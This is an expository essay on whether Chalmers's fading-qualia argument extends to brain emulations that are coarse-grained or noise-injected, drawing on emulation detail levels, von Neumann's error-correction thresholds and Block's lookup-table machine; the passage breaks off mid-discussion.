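# Fading-Qualia Arguments for Brain Emulations Made Coarser or Noisier

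## The fading-qualia argument and what it assumes

The fading-qualia argument is a thought experiment about what would happen to a person's conscious experience if artificial parts gradually took over the brain's work. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he used it to argue that a silicon copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original.

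The same kind of reasoning applies, though less straightforwardly, to a mind that deteriorates. Suppose a computer is running a faithful model of a human brain, and an engineer degrades the model in small steps, by simplifying its parts or making them unreliable. The series starts with a full human experience, assuming such a model can be conscious at all, and ends with a program that does nothing of interest. In between, experience might fade gradually, stay as it was until the model's behavior breaks down, or stop suddenly. To work out which to expect, we need to know what the original argument assumes, because a degraded series doesn't meet all of its assumptions.

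### Emulation, organization and grain

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, imagine making one by scanning the brain's structure and writing software that behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguish this from a simulation, which has to match only the brain's outputs and not its inner workings. In their notation, a system in state x(t) with input I moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the system if its outputs match within a tolerance. It emulates the system if its states also change according to f, apart from a relabeling of the states.

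A small machine can illustrate the other terms. It is a box with a light sensor, a clock and a buzzer, and it has two switches inside. At each tick of the clock, switch A turns on if there is light and off if there isn't, and switch B takes the position A had one tick earlier. The buzzer sounds when both switches are on, which happens after two ticks of light in a row.

This description gives the box's functional organization, which is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies a functional organization by listing a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which earlier states and inputs lead to later states and outputs. The list doesn't include what the components are made of, so three people in a field could realize the same organization as the box if two of them raised and lowered a hand in place of the switches and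 the third shouted when both hands were up.

The box's behavioral dispositions are what it would do for every sequence of light and dark it could receive, including sequences that never occur. Whether a description settles those dispositions depends on its grain, which is how finely it divides the system into parts and the parts into states. Describing the box as a single part with two states, buzzing and silent, is too coarse. A silent box with switch A on will buzz after one more tick of light and a silent box with both switches off won't, but this description assigns both the same state. Three states are enough: dark at the last tick, light at the last tick only, and light at the last two ticks. This description ignores the position of switch B whenever A is off, but that position never affects what the box does.

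Chalmers specifies a brain's functional organization at a grain fine enough to determine its behavioral dispositions. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough and allows that a coarser level might be. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states. The second condition is needed because a person's sleeping twin may have the same organization but isn't having the same experiences. The argument supports the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that functional isomorphs have qualitatively identical experiences.

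The principle is conditional. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is compatible with a human brain having no possible isomorphs except other brains. If chips can't do what neurons do, the principle doesn't apply to any silicon systems.

### From a person to Robot

Opponents of the principle have usually argued from outlandish examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China passing signals in the pattern of a brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes doing the same. They take it as obvious that neither system would be conscious. Chalmers answers that it is just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Such intuitions leave the two sides in a standoff, which he tries to break with intermediate cases.

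He wasn't the first to do so. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1980, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, that on Searle's view a person whose neurons gave way to chips would keep talking as before and eventually stop meaning anything by it, and Savitt and Cuda discussed similar replacements in the same decade. Chalmers's contribution is to turn the story into an argument, which runs roughly like this:

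1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, is a functional isomorph of a conscious person and has no experience at all.
2. A series of very small changes leads from the person to Robot, and functional organization stays the same at every step.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes in a single step or passes through faded stages on its way out.
4. It is very implausible that experience vanishes in a single step.
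5. It is very implausible that experience fades while organization stays the same.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Speaks's (2018) teaching handout, *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. The longer form is more useful here because degradation interferes with only some of its steps.

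The series in step 2 begins when a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones for the chip, then turn its output back into signals the neighboring neurons can use. Next the surgeon replaces two adjacent neurons, which need no converters between them because their chips can exchange digital signals directly. The silicon regions grow in this way, with biochemistry remaining only at their edges, until no biochemistry is left. If the glial cells that surround neurons turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces those too. Throughout, the brain stays connected to its body, which behaves as it always did.

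Suppose now that experience vanishes at a single step. Replacing one neuron would then eliminate a rich visual field, and switching back and forth between the neuron and its chip would make the field disappear and return. Chalmers objects that this would require "brute discontinuities" in the laws of nature of a kind found nowhere else, and that any particular point for the loss, such as half or three quarters silicon, would be arbitrary. In the later paper *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) extends the objection by taking the component whose replacement supposedly ends experience and replacing its subcomponents one at a time. Either experience fades across these smaller steps, or the whole loss depends on a still smaller part.

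The remaining possibility is that experience fades. To show what this would involve, Chalmers imagines a system about halfway along, whom he calls Joe. The original person is at a noisy basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. Joe is in the same situation, but his experience is much fainter. He sees pale pink where the person sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as a twinge. Many shades of red that look different to the person look the same to Joe. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the person, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms, distinguishes the shades when asked, and complains about the noise. If judgments are a matter of how a system functions, he also sincerely judges that his experience is as vivid and detailed as he says. He is conscious and reasonable, but he is wrong about nearly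 everything he feels and has no way to find out.

Chalmers finds this hard to believe because, as far as anyone knows, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are not distracted or irrational. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes with it.

"Possible" and "impossible" here refer to what the laws of nature permit. Chalmers concedes that Joe is conceivable and may involve no contradiction, but he denies that the laws of the actual world would produce a Joe. This restriction makes the argument easier to defend, since a merely conceivable Joe doesn't refute it. It also means that premise 5 rests on an empirical generalization about introspection, and such generalizations can have exceptions.

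Blindness denial, in which people who have lost their sight insist that they can see, is an obvious candidate for an exception. Chalmers replies that these patients have damaged belief-forming mechanisms, whereas Joe's work as well as anybody's, because Joe is by hypothesis functionally isomorphic to a healthy person. Mogensen reports Block's objection that, on a natural reading, the processes Joe uses to introspect are malfunctioning badly. To count him as healthy because his organization is intact is to assume that only organization matters, which is the point at issue. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't make Joe any less strange. Mogensen, who rejects the argument on other grounds, would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair it.

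### Searle's trapped patient

Searle had already told a version of the story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) in which the patient is not mistaken about their experience. As silicon replaces more of the brain, the patient's field of experience shrinks, and the patient knows it. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what it is, the patient wants to shout that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. The patient's behavior stays the same while they lose conscious control of it and then lose consciousness entirely.

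If this could happen, premise 5 would lose much of its support, because the faded subject would have true beliefs about the fading and merely be unable to express them. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could constitute these beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before the operation, when they helped to support thoughts about basketball, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, so no process in the system corresponds to the patient's horror or wish to cry out. Someone could still insist that the patient has these beliefs, but the beliefs would then be independent of everything that happens in the brain, as in a strong form of dualism.

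The reply works well against anyone who thinks that a change of belief requires some change in how a system works. This premise is weaker than the claim that belief is nothing but function. A change of material alone might conceivably make someone experience pale pink instead of red, but a switch from enjoying a game to believing oneself stuck in a nightmare would be a much larger difference to get from the same pattern of activity. However, the reply depends on the pattern being exactly the same. A chip that did its neuron's job slightly differently would leave some room, perhaps very little, for a difference in belief.

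Chalmers's second argument, which he calls dancing qualia, opposes the idea that an isomorph might have experiences of a different kind, say blue where the person has red. He divides the series into ten stretches. The step from red to blue is too large to consist of ten unnoticeable ones, so two neighboring systems must differ noticeably in experience while differing in at most a tenth of their parts. He then imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch should make the person's experience alternate between noticeably different colors, yet because the two circuits do the same job, the person will never show surprise or be disposed to say that anything has changed. The argument also works against absent qualia, with experience alternating between vivid and faint. It leaves a small gap, because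 a person might not notice a swap between two nearly identical shades, and a sequence of very slight degradations could in principle escape the argument for the same reason. In 1995 Chalmers found this argument more convincing than fading qualia, but Mogensen notes that he has since come to consider fading qualia the stronger.

### What the series holds fixed

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers applies the argument to emulations. He supposes that computational elements perfectly duplicate the input and output behavior of each neuron, and of any smaller parts that matter, so the emulation is a functional isomorph of the brain. If consciousness were lost during a piece-by-piece transfer to the computer, it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade, and he rejects both for the same reasons as before. He observes that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.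 If consciousness depends on organization in the way that being a computer does, then a "good enough" simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious. The argument covers only perfect duplicates, so it doesn't establish how imperfect a simulation could be and still be conscious.

Chalmers deliberately restricts his principle to systems that keep the original organization. Searle mentions another possible outcome of the surgery, in which the implants slowly paralyze the patient or impair the brain in some other way. Chalmers sets this outcome aside as irrelevant because the resulting system has lost that organization. That is fair for his purposes, but an emulation that an engineer has made cruder or less reliable may well have lost it too.

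Three claims in the argument depend on Joe having the same organization as the original person. Joe talks like the original person because his parts interact as the original parts did. For the same reason, Chalmers calls Joe rational and unimpaired, and the system has no room for the trapped patient's beliefs. If the organization were different, each claim would need a separate defense.

Coarse-graining is one of two ways the box with the buzzer can lose its original organization. It replaces many parts or states with fewer, so that some differences in the original drop out. Suppose we replace the box's two switches with a single dial that has three positions, for dark at the last tick, light at the last tick only, and light at the last two. Nothing in the new box corresponds to the position of switch B when the last tick was dark, so its organization is different at the original grain. Yet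 it buzzes for exactly the same sequences of light, and the two boxes are still functional isomorphs at the three-state grain. Mogensen similarly argues that replacing parts of a brain coarser than single neurons might keep all of the system's behavioral capacities, and would then also preserve its fine-grained organization by Chalmers's definition. Some coarsened systems may therefore still satisfy the principle as stated, depending on the grain at which one compares them with the originals.

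The other way is noise injection, making parts give the wrong output with some probability. If switch B stays off one time in a hundred when it should go on, the box will be silent one time in a hundred after exactly two ticks of light. Most of the time nobody would notice the change, but the box's dispositions are now different, so it is not an isomorph of the original under any description fine enough to capture them.

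Real brains complicate the comparison because they are themselves noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to differ from its original as long as it behaves within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They also suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. An emulation could meet this weaker standard without matching its original neuron for neuron, so Chalmers's principle, read strictly, might not cover it even before it was made coarser or noisier. Anyone who applies the argument to such emulations has to allow some mismatch from the start and justify a limit on it.

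## Making an emulation coarser or noisier, and finding where behavior breaks

An engineer can degrade an emulation by modeling larger parts, storing the parts' states less precisely, or introducing errors into the parts' behavior. The first two methods are coarse-graining, and the third is noise injection. The engineer can make all of these changes in very small steps, and can even introduce larger parts gradually by simplifying one neuron at a time.

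The breaking point in such a series is the level of coarseness or noise at which behavioral dispositions first change appreciably. Before that point the emulation, like Joe, still talks and acts as the original person would. The point is hard to find because the original brain is noisy too and never responds in quite the same way twice.

### How large the modeled parts are

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail for an emulation, with level 1 the coarsest. They adapted the levels from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

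| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing at a high level, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
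| 7–9 | Proteins, gene expression, and where protein complexes sit in the cell |
| 10 | Positions and random behavior of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Each coarser level leaves out more detail about a single neuron. At level 5, the program divides the neuron's branches into many short compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each. At level 4, it can treat the whole neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An input's location on the branches then has no effect, unless the programmer adjusts the input's strength to account for it. At level 3, the program also stops tracking individual firings, so it treats ten evenly spaced firings in a second the same as a burst of ten followed by silence.

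The workshop participants took an informal poll on how much of this detail an emulation needs, and most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought parts of the brain might need level 8 or 9, at least in the first emulations. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer is probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute to the brain's computing. These were educated guesses that nobody has yet tested by emulating a human brain.

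Where behavior breaks also depends on what the emulation is supposed to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behavior and learning from one whose activity resembles a particular person's brain more than any other brain. A coarse model might lose that person's memories and habits of speech but still be a competent human being who could hold a sensible conversation about a basketball game. By the definition of behavioral dispositions used here, its behavior has broken, because it no longer does what the original would do.

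Coarse models can work only where the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large, slow processes don't depend on the details of small, fast ones. Computers have it, since one can predict what a program will do from the bits without following the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks it, a model that leaves out the small eddies will get the large ones wrong. The evidence on brains is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes grow. But brains produce meaningful activity despite a great deal of noise, which would be hard to explain if every small disturbance grew.

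Some direct evidence comes from models of one brain area at two levels of detail. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of a model of mouse primary visual cortex, one with biophysically detailed neurons and one with point neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, sources of input and targets. The two versions therefore have the same wiring but different neurons, although even the detailed version uses simple neurons in a ring around its core.

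The team compared the two versions with each other and with recordings from awake mice that were looking at visual stimuli. Both versions performed similarly on firing-rate distributions, which show how many neurons fire once a second, how many fire five times a second, and so on. These distributions don't show which neurons fire when, so two networks could match on them while responding differently to the same picture. The team also tuned the networks to reproduce experimental data, which may account for some of the resemblance. An earlier 45,000-neuron model of one layer of the same area still did well enough on many measurements after extreme simplification, but it matched the experiments less closely.

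A large loss of detail inside neurons can therefore leave some statistics of a circuit nearly unchanged. This gives some support to the view that the breaking point lies at level 4 or coarser. It doesn't show that a whole animal's behavior would survive the same change, because a patch of visual cortex has no behavior to compare.

### How precisely the program stores their states

The engineer can also keep every neuron and describe its state more crudely. Storing a neuron's voltage in 4 bits instead of 8 reduces the number of values the program can distinguish from 256 to 16. Sandberg and Bostrom give the ratio of signal to rounding error as about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels for M bits, or roughly 6 decibels per bit. With 16 bits, each step is about one part in 65,000 of the full range. They argue that a program can easily keep its rounding errors below the noise that unreliable synapses, heat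 and electrical interference produce in the brain, so further precision would add nothing useful.

This argument is good for a single reading of a voltage but weaker for anything that builds up gradually, because rounding errors don't average out as noise does. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 0.500 and each lesson should add 0.002, so that its strength after 100 lessons should be 0.700. If the program stores strengths to the nearest 0.01, it rounds 0.502 back to 0.50 after every lesson, and the strength never changes. If the program instead stores the strength precisely but reads it with a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, a single reading can be off by ten times the largest rounding error, but readings taken after 100 lessons will average 0.700.

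The same example shows how a smooth increase in coarseness can produce an abrupt change in behavior. When the steps are slightly smaller than 0.004, the program rounds the change from each lesson up to a full step, and the synapse changes almost twice as fast as it should. When the steps are slightly larger than 0.004, the program rounds the change down to zero, and the synapse stays the same.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, uses this difference to question whether a digital emulation could succeed at all. He cites experiments from 1991 in which A. F. Murray trained a small neural network to recognize vowels. Limiting the number of bits made the network learn worse, while analog noise of around 20% on its connection strengths and activities made it learn better. Shores concludes that the brain's continuous variation may be necessary for learning and that simulated noise might not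 be an adequate substitute.

The experiments show only that coarse rounding and noise have different effects. An engineer who sees learning suffer can use more bits, as a commentary on Shores's paper points out. The engineer can even keep the coarse steps and round at random. If the program rounds a synaptic strength of 0.502 up to 0.51 one time in five and down to 0.50 otherwise, the strength will be right on average and the synapse will learn at the proper rate. Adding noise to a coarse emulation can therefore restore behavior that coarseness alone had destroyed, so a series of emulations that combines both kinds of degradation need not get steadily worse.

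### Unreliable hardware and programmed noise

An emulation's mistakes can come from the computer or from the program. If the hardware is unreliable, a worn transistor or a stray particle sometimes flips a bit, and the machine departs from its instructions. A program can also be written to produce errors on hardware that works perfectly. Each time it updates a neuron, the program draws a random number and gives the wrong output if the number falls below a chosen limit.

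The box with the buzzer can have either hardware noise or programmed noise. It has hardware noise if a dirty contact keeps switch B from going on one time in a hundred. To get programmed noise, we give the box a perfect switch and a long printed list of random numbers from 1 to 100. Each time B should go on, the box reads the next number and keeps B off if that number is 1. Someone who hears only the buzzer couldn't tell the two boxes apart, since both fail equally often and at equally unpredictable times.

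The boxes differ inside because the second has an extra part, the list, and its failures depend on that part. If we wind the list back to the start and repeat the same pattern of light, the same failures will happen at the same ticks. Fixing the list and its starting position therefore determines what the box would do for every sequence of light and dark, while the box with the dirty contact may have only a probability of each response. Behavioral dispositions in the noisy case are therefore best understood as probabilities of outputs given inputs. In this sense, the boxes have the same dispositions as long as nobody fixes the list's starting point.

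Hardware noise is also harder to confine. A programmer can limit errors to neurons' outputs and choose their size, but a faulty memory chip can corrupt anything stored in it, by a little or a lot. If the chip stores the number 200 in 8 bits, flipping the last bit gives 201 and flipping the first gives 72. If the flipped bit belongs to an instruction, the program may crash. A thought experiment therefore has to specify which parts fail and how, because "1% noise" can describe a person with slightly unreliable neurons or a computer that stops within a fraction of a second.

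A faithful emulation may contain programmed noise from the beginning. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some processes in neurons involve so few molecules that chance decides whether a gene switches on. They also describe stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a sensory system detect a faint signal it would otherwise miss. They think an emulation is very unlikely to need true randomness, and they propose using a generator whose sequence takes a very long time to repeat, or a physical device if necessary. An engineer can degrade the emulation by raising the noise above the brain's own level, but lowering it too far could also change the emulation's behavior.

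### Comparing an emulation with a noisy original

Suppose that a person offered tea or coffee in exactly the same situation would choose tea 70% of the time. If the person takes tea and the emulation takes coffee, the mismatch is almost no evidence that the emulation is inaccurate, because the person might also have taken coffee. Even the same person, put in that situation twice, could fail a test that compares single histories.

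The right way to compare an emulation with the original is by the range of outputs each produces. In principle, one would start the original many times from the same state with the same inputs, record how often each output occurs, and do the same with the emulation. Nobody can reset a living brain to run this test, but it makes clear what it means to say that behavior is unchanged.

It isn't enough for each of the emulation's outputs to fall somewhere in the original's range. An emulation that always chooses tea never does anything the person wouldn't do, but it has lost a disposition to choose coffee. The frequencies have to match as well. A standard measure of the mismatch adds up the differences in probability over all possible outputs and halves the total:

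d = ½ Σ |P(output) − Q(output)|

P gives the original's probabilities and Q the emulation's. If the emulation chooses tea 60% of the time, d is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1. The measure is zero when the two behave alike and one when they have no outputs in common. "Appreciably" in the definition of the breaking point means that d exceeds some small limit for at least one possible input. The limit is a matter of choice, and testing may miss a small breach. With 100 trials each for the original and the emulation, a difference between 70% and 60% is only about one and a half times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 trials each, it is nearly five times the standard error.

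The outputs should also be whole sequences of behavior. A person undecided about an election might speak for either side, but wouldn't change sides with every sentence. An emulation that did could stay within the person's range in each sentence but be far outside it over the whole conversation.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that because brains are noisy, a duplicate can be imperfect. As Godfrey-Smith (2023) explains the argument in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, noise in a biological system means that the result of any operation falls within a band of possibilities, and a duplicate only has to produce a result somewhere in that band. That result may differ from what the brain actually does on that occasion, but the brain could have produced it if its noise had been different. Chalmers concludes that for cognitive capacities, "a close approximation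 is as good as the real thing."

Godfrey-Smith replies that the argument covers only one operation at a time. Neurons change as a result of their own activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so the rules a brain follows keep changing. Over time, small differences between a brain and its duplicate will compound. He also rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware. A replacement part might act a millisecond late, or two processes might be slightly less synchronized, and it makes no sense to ask how much of this a "perfect" duplicate may have, because functional similarity comes in degrees. As artificial parts replace neurons, the system's fine details change, and he sees no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

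The claim about accumulation is right for some errors and wrong for others. Suppose each neuron in a chain of 100 passes on its signal with an independent random variation of about 1 millisecond. The variations partly cancel, so the arrival time at the end of the chain varies by about √100 = 10 milliseconds. Now suppose each neuron is replaced with a chip that has the same variation but is 1 millisecond late on average. Each chip is well within the normal range, but the chain is on average 100 milliseconds late, ten times its normal variation. A consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of parts, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

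Chalmers's argument therefore needs a stronger condition than staying in the band. If each replacement part has exactly the same probability of each output as the neuron did, given the same inputs and state, then the whole system has the same probability of each history, and no difference accumulates. This holds even as neurons change with use, provided the replacement's state changes by the same rules. If the probabilities differ slightly, the only general guarantee is that the total difference is at most the difference per update multiplied by the number of updates. This guarantee is very weak for a brain, because a hundred billion neurons updating a thousand times a second make 10¹⁴ updates each second. To guarantee that d stays below 0.01 for even one second, each update would have to match to within one part in 10¹⁶.

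That figure is for the worst case, in which all the discrepancies add up in the same direction and nothing corrects them. Real systems can do much better. A silicon duplicate will differ from a brain in some details, as Godfrey-Smith rightly says, but whether those differences grow enough to change its behavior depends on how the system handles them.

His point about degrees is harder to dismiss, but it weakens the argument from a degraded series less than Chalmers's original one, because nobody claims that a coarsened emulation is a perfect duplicate. The brain offers a rough standard for how much difference matters, since its timing varies by milliseconds from one occasion to the next without any apparent loss of experience. In a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, the commenter MichaelStJules suggests a more generous standard. Human brains also vary a good deal from one another, so errors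 are tolerable as long as the result still resembles a plausible state of some plausible conscious brain. That would allow an emulation to drift a long way from the person it started as. This standard might be a reasonable guide to whether the emulation is conscious, but we can't use it to determine whether the emulation has the original person's dispositions.

### How gradual noise produces a steep break

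The simplest way for small errors to become large ones is through a long chain of steps that must all succeed. If noise makes each step fail independently 0.01% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At an error rate of 0.1% the probability falls to 37%, and at 1% it is about 4 in 100,000. A hundredfold increase in the error rate can therefore take the chain from usually working to almost never working.

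This overstates the damage in one respect, because a second error can undo a first. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics*, considered a memory unit that has to hold a single yes or no and flips by mistake with probability e in each cycle. If r is the probability that it still holds the right answer after s cycles, then

r − ½ = (1 − 2e)ˢ (r₀ − ½)

where r₀ is the probability at the start. With e = 0.01 and a correct start, the memory is right 91% of the time after 10 cycles and 57% after 100. After 1,000 cycles it is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann emphasized that the trouble with such a machine isn't so much that it gives incorrect results as that it gives irrelevant ones. A memory that was always wrong would still be useful, since one could reverse its answers. A memory that is right half the time has lost all connection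 with what it was supposed to store.

John von Neumann believed that reliable machines could be built from unreliable parts. Sun (2025) recounts in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that he had noticed that animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components. His method was to build three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which passes on the answer given by at least two of them.

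Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. Together these make 3p² − 2p³, the probability that the majority is wrong. The gate itself also fails with probability e, and when it fails it reverses its answer. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability:

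p′ = (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + e(1 − (3p² − 2p³)) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

A long computation repeats this at every stage, and the p′ from one stage becomes the p of the next. If the gates fail 1% of the time and the signals start out wrong 20% of the time, the error falls to 11% after one vote, then to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%. It can never fall below 1%, because the last gate also fails 1% of the time.

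The error stops changing when p′ = p. One solution is p = ½, where the signal carries no information. Dividing it out leaves (1 − 2e)p² − (1 − 2e)p + e = 0, and the smaller root is the level at which the error settles:

p = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

The square root is real only if e is at most 1/6. At exactly 1/6, the square root is zero and p is ½, so the useful solution equals the useless one. Sun derives the same threshold slightly more directly, from the discriminant of the quadratic.

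| Gate error | Error at which the signal settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16% | 37.9% |
| 1/6 (16.7%) or more | 50% |

At low error rates, making the gates 1 percentage point worse makes the signal about 1 point worse. Raising the gates' error rate from 15% to 16% makes the signal nearly 7 points worse, and at the threshold, about 16.7%, no information is left in the signal. Above the threshold, votes can't preserve the signal, however good it was at the start. With gates that fail 20% of the time, an error of 1% grows to 20%, 26%, 30% and 33% in the first four votes and then rises slowly toward 50%.

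The curve for a single signal is steep but has no jump, though the behavior of a larger system can come much closer to one. Von Neumann also proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and judging the bundle by how many of its lines agree. Suppose a bundle of 10,001 lines is refreshed 1,000 times, with each new line set by a majority gate that reads three randomly chosen old lines. If the gates fail 16% of the time, about 38% of the lines end up wrong. The other 62% still form a clear majority, so counting the lines gives the right answer practically every time. If the gates fail 17% of the time, half the lines end up wrong and the count is no better than a coin toss.

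Behavior is therefore a poor indicator of how much has gone wrong inside an emulation in a degraded series. An emulation with good error correction could behave almost normally while one in ten of its parts gave the wrong output, then break down after a very small further increase in noise. An emulation without correction would show its first faults at a much lower noise level.

The 1/6 threshold applies only to votes of three. Sun extends the calculation to larger votes, and the resulting formula gives thresholds of about 23% for five votes, 27% for seven and 30% for nine, approaching 50% as the votes grow larger. Circuits of NAND gates, which output "no" only when both inputs are "yes," tolerate less error, about 8.9% according to the documentation of the model-checking program PRISM. Sun also reports a proof by Evans and Schulman that gates with three inputs can't compute reliably in any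 arrangement if they fail more than about 21% of the time.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which von Neumann called a simplification. If the three copies always fail together, the vote passes on their shared mistake. Coarse-graining causes this kind of failure, because three copies of the same crude neuron model, given the same inputs, make the same rounding errors. Redundancy can hide a great deal of noise, but it can't restore distinctions that every copy has lost. The breaking point for coarseness therefore depends on which details the brain uses, and adding copies won't change it unless they are coarse in different ways.

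The threshold for an emulation would have to come from experiments on the emulation, since von Neumann's table doesn't give a brain's breaking point. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Presumably brains have better ways of coping with errors than repeated votes, or their tasks can tolerate more errors.

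Different behaviors will also break at different levels of noise. With an uncorrected error rate of 1% per step, a response that takes 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, while one that takes 1,000 almost always contains a mistake. The emulation's behavioral dispositions as a whole have changed as soon as the responses that take many steps begin to fail. At that stage it might fail to follow a complicated argument but still be able to name the color of a uniform.

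## Applying the argument before and after behavior breaks

Suppose an engineer has coarsened an emulation, but not enough to break its behavior. It still talks about the basketball game as the original person would. If its experience has still faded, it is as wrong about what it feels as Joe was, even though it reasons as well as the original person. Chalmers's objection to fading seems to apply here too. If it does, the emulation's experience should stay the same until its behavior breaks.

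### While behavior stays the same

Organizational invariance alone doesn't establish this result. An emulation made of point neurons lacks the currents that flow through the branches of real neurons, so at that level of detail its organization differs from the brain's. The two may still share a coarser organization, in which neurons fire and how each firing affects the others. The principle applies to the emulation only if this coarser level is the one that matters for consciousness. Chalmers allows for this when he writes that "a coarser level might also work."

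He considers a grain suitable if it determines behavioral dispositions. Someone could accept that point neurons would produce the same behavior and still think that experience depends on the currents inside real neurons. Telling this person that the coarser organization is enough would beg the question. So would telling someone who thinks biochemistry matters that Robot has the right organization.

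We can also apply the fading-qualia argument to removing fine detail from an emulation, rather than replacing biochemistry. An engineer simplifies the emulation one neuron at a time. If the final model has no experience and the loss was gradual, some intermediate emulation is conscious and reasons normally but is badly mistaken about what it feels.

Joe's normal speech, rationality and lack of hidden beliefs all followed from the fact that he had the person's organization, so they need other support when the emulation is coarser or noisier. Before its behavior breaks, the emulation is guaranteed to speak normally. Its behavior is also good evidence that it is rational, since it would solve the same problems and catch the same mistakes as the original in a conversation of any length.

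Hidden beliefs are harder to rule out. Chalmers holds that a belief must show up in some internal process, even if it never affects behavior. Coarse-graining removes distinctions between states and adds none. As long as the model goes through the same coarse states as the brain did, it has fewer distinct states than the brain that could encode an extra belief such as "I am going blind." Noise makes an extra belief more possible, because errors put parts into combinations that the original never reached. But random errors are unlikely to produce such a belief, because they change from moment to moment, and a belief that one is going blind would have to last and connect with other beliefs.

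An emulation with good error correction may even keep its organization at a coarser grain. In von Neumann's bundles, many lines could be wrong while the majority stayed right. Such a machine works differently from a noiseless one when described line by line, but the two are practically the same if we record only whether most lines in each bundle carry a yes or a no.

The objection to fading therefore extends to coarser or noisier emulations, as long as they still make the same judgments as the original. An emulation could behave the same way as the original without making the same judgments.

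### A table of stored replies

A machine could behave like a person without making any judgments. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation but process information so differently that only one is intelligent. By intelligence he means having thought or reason. His best-known example is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its makers list every possible conversation of that length and store those in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line.

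To match a particular person, the makers would store the replies that person would give, with a probability for each when the person might give any of several. Unlike a recording, the result would have a reply for every conversation, including those that never take place.

The box with the buzzer shows how such a table replaces organization with storage. The table has one row for every sequence of light and dark up to ten ticks long, and each row gives the box's response. Reproducing the behavior of two switches this way takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows. A table for conversations needs far more. If a person makes 20 remarks and chooses each from a list of only 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth.

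A table for a whole human life surely couldn't exist in our universe, and Chalmers is concerned only with what the laws of nature permit, so it is fair not to worry about encountering one. But a table for a narrow skill, such as naming colors, could be small enough to build, and the reasoning should lead to a sensible conclusion about that table too.

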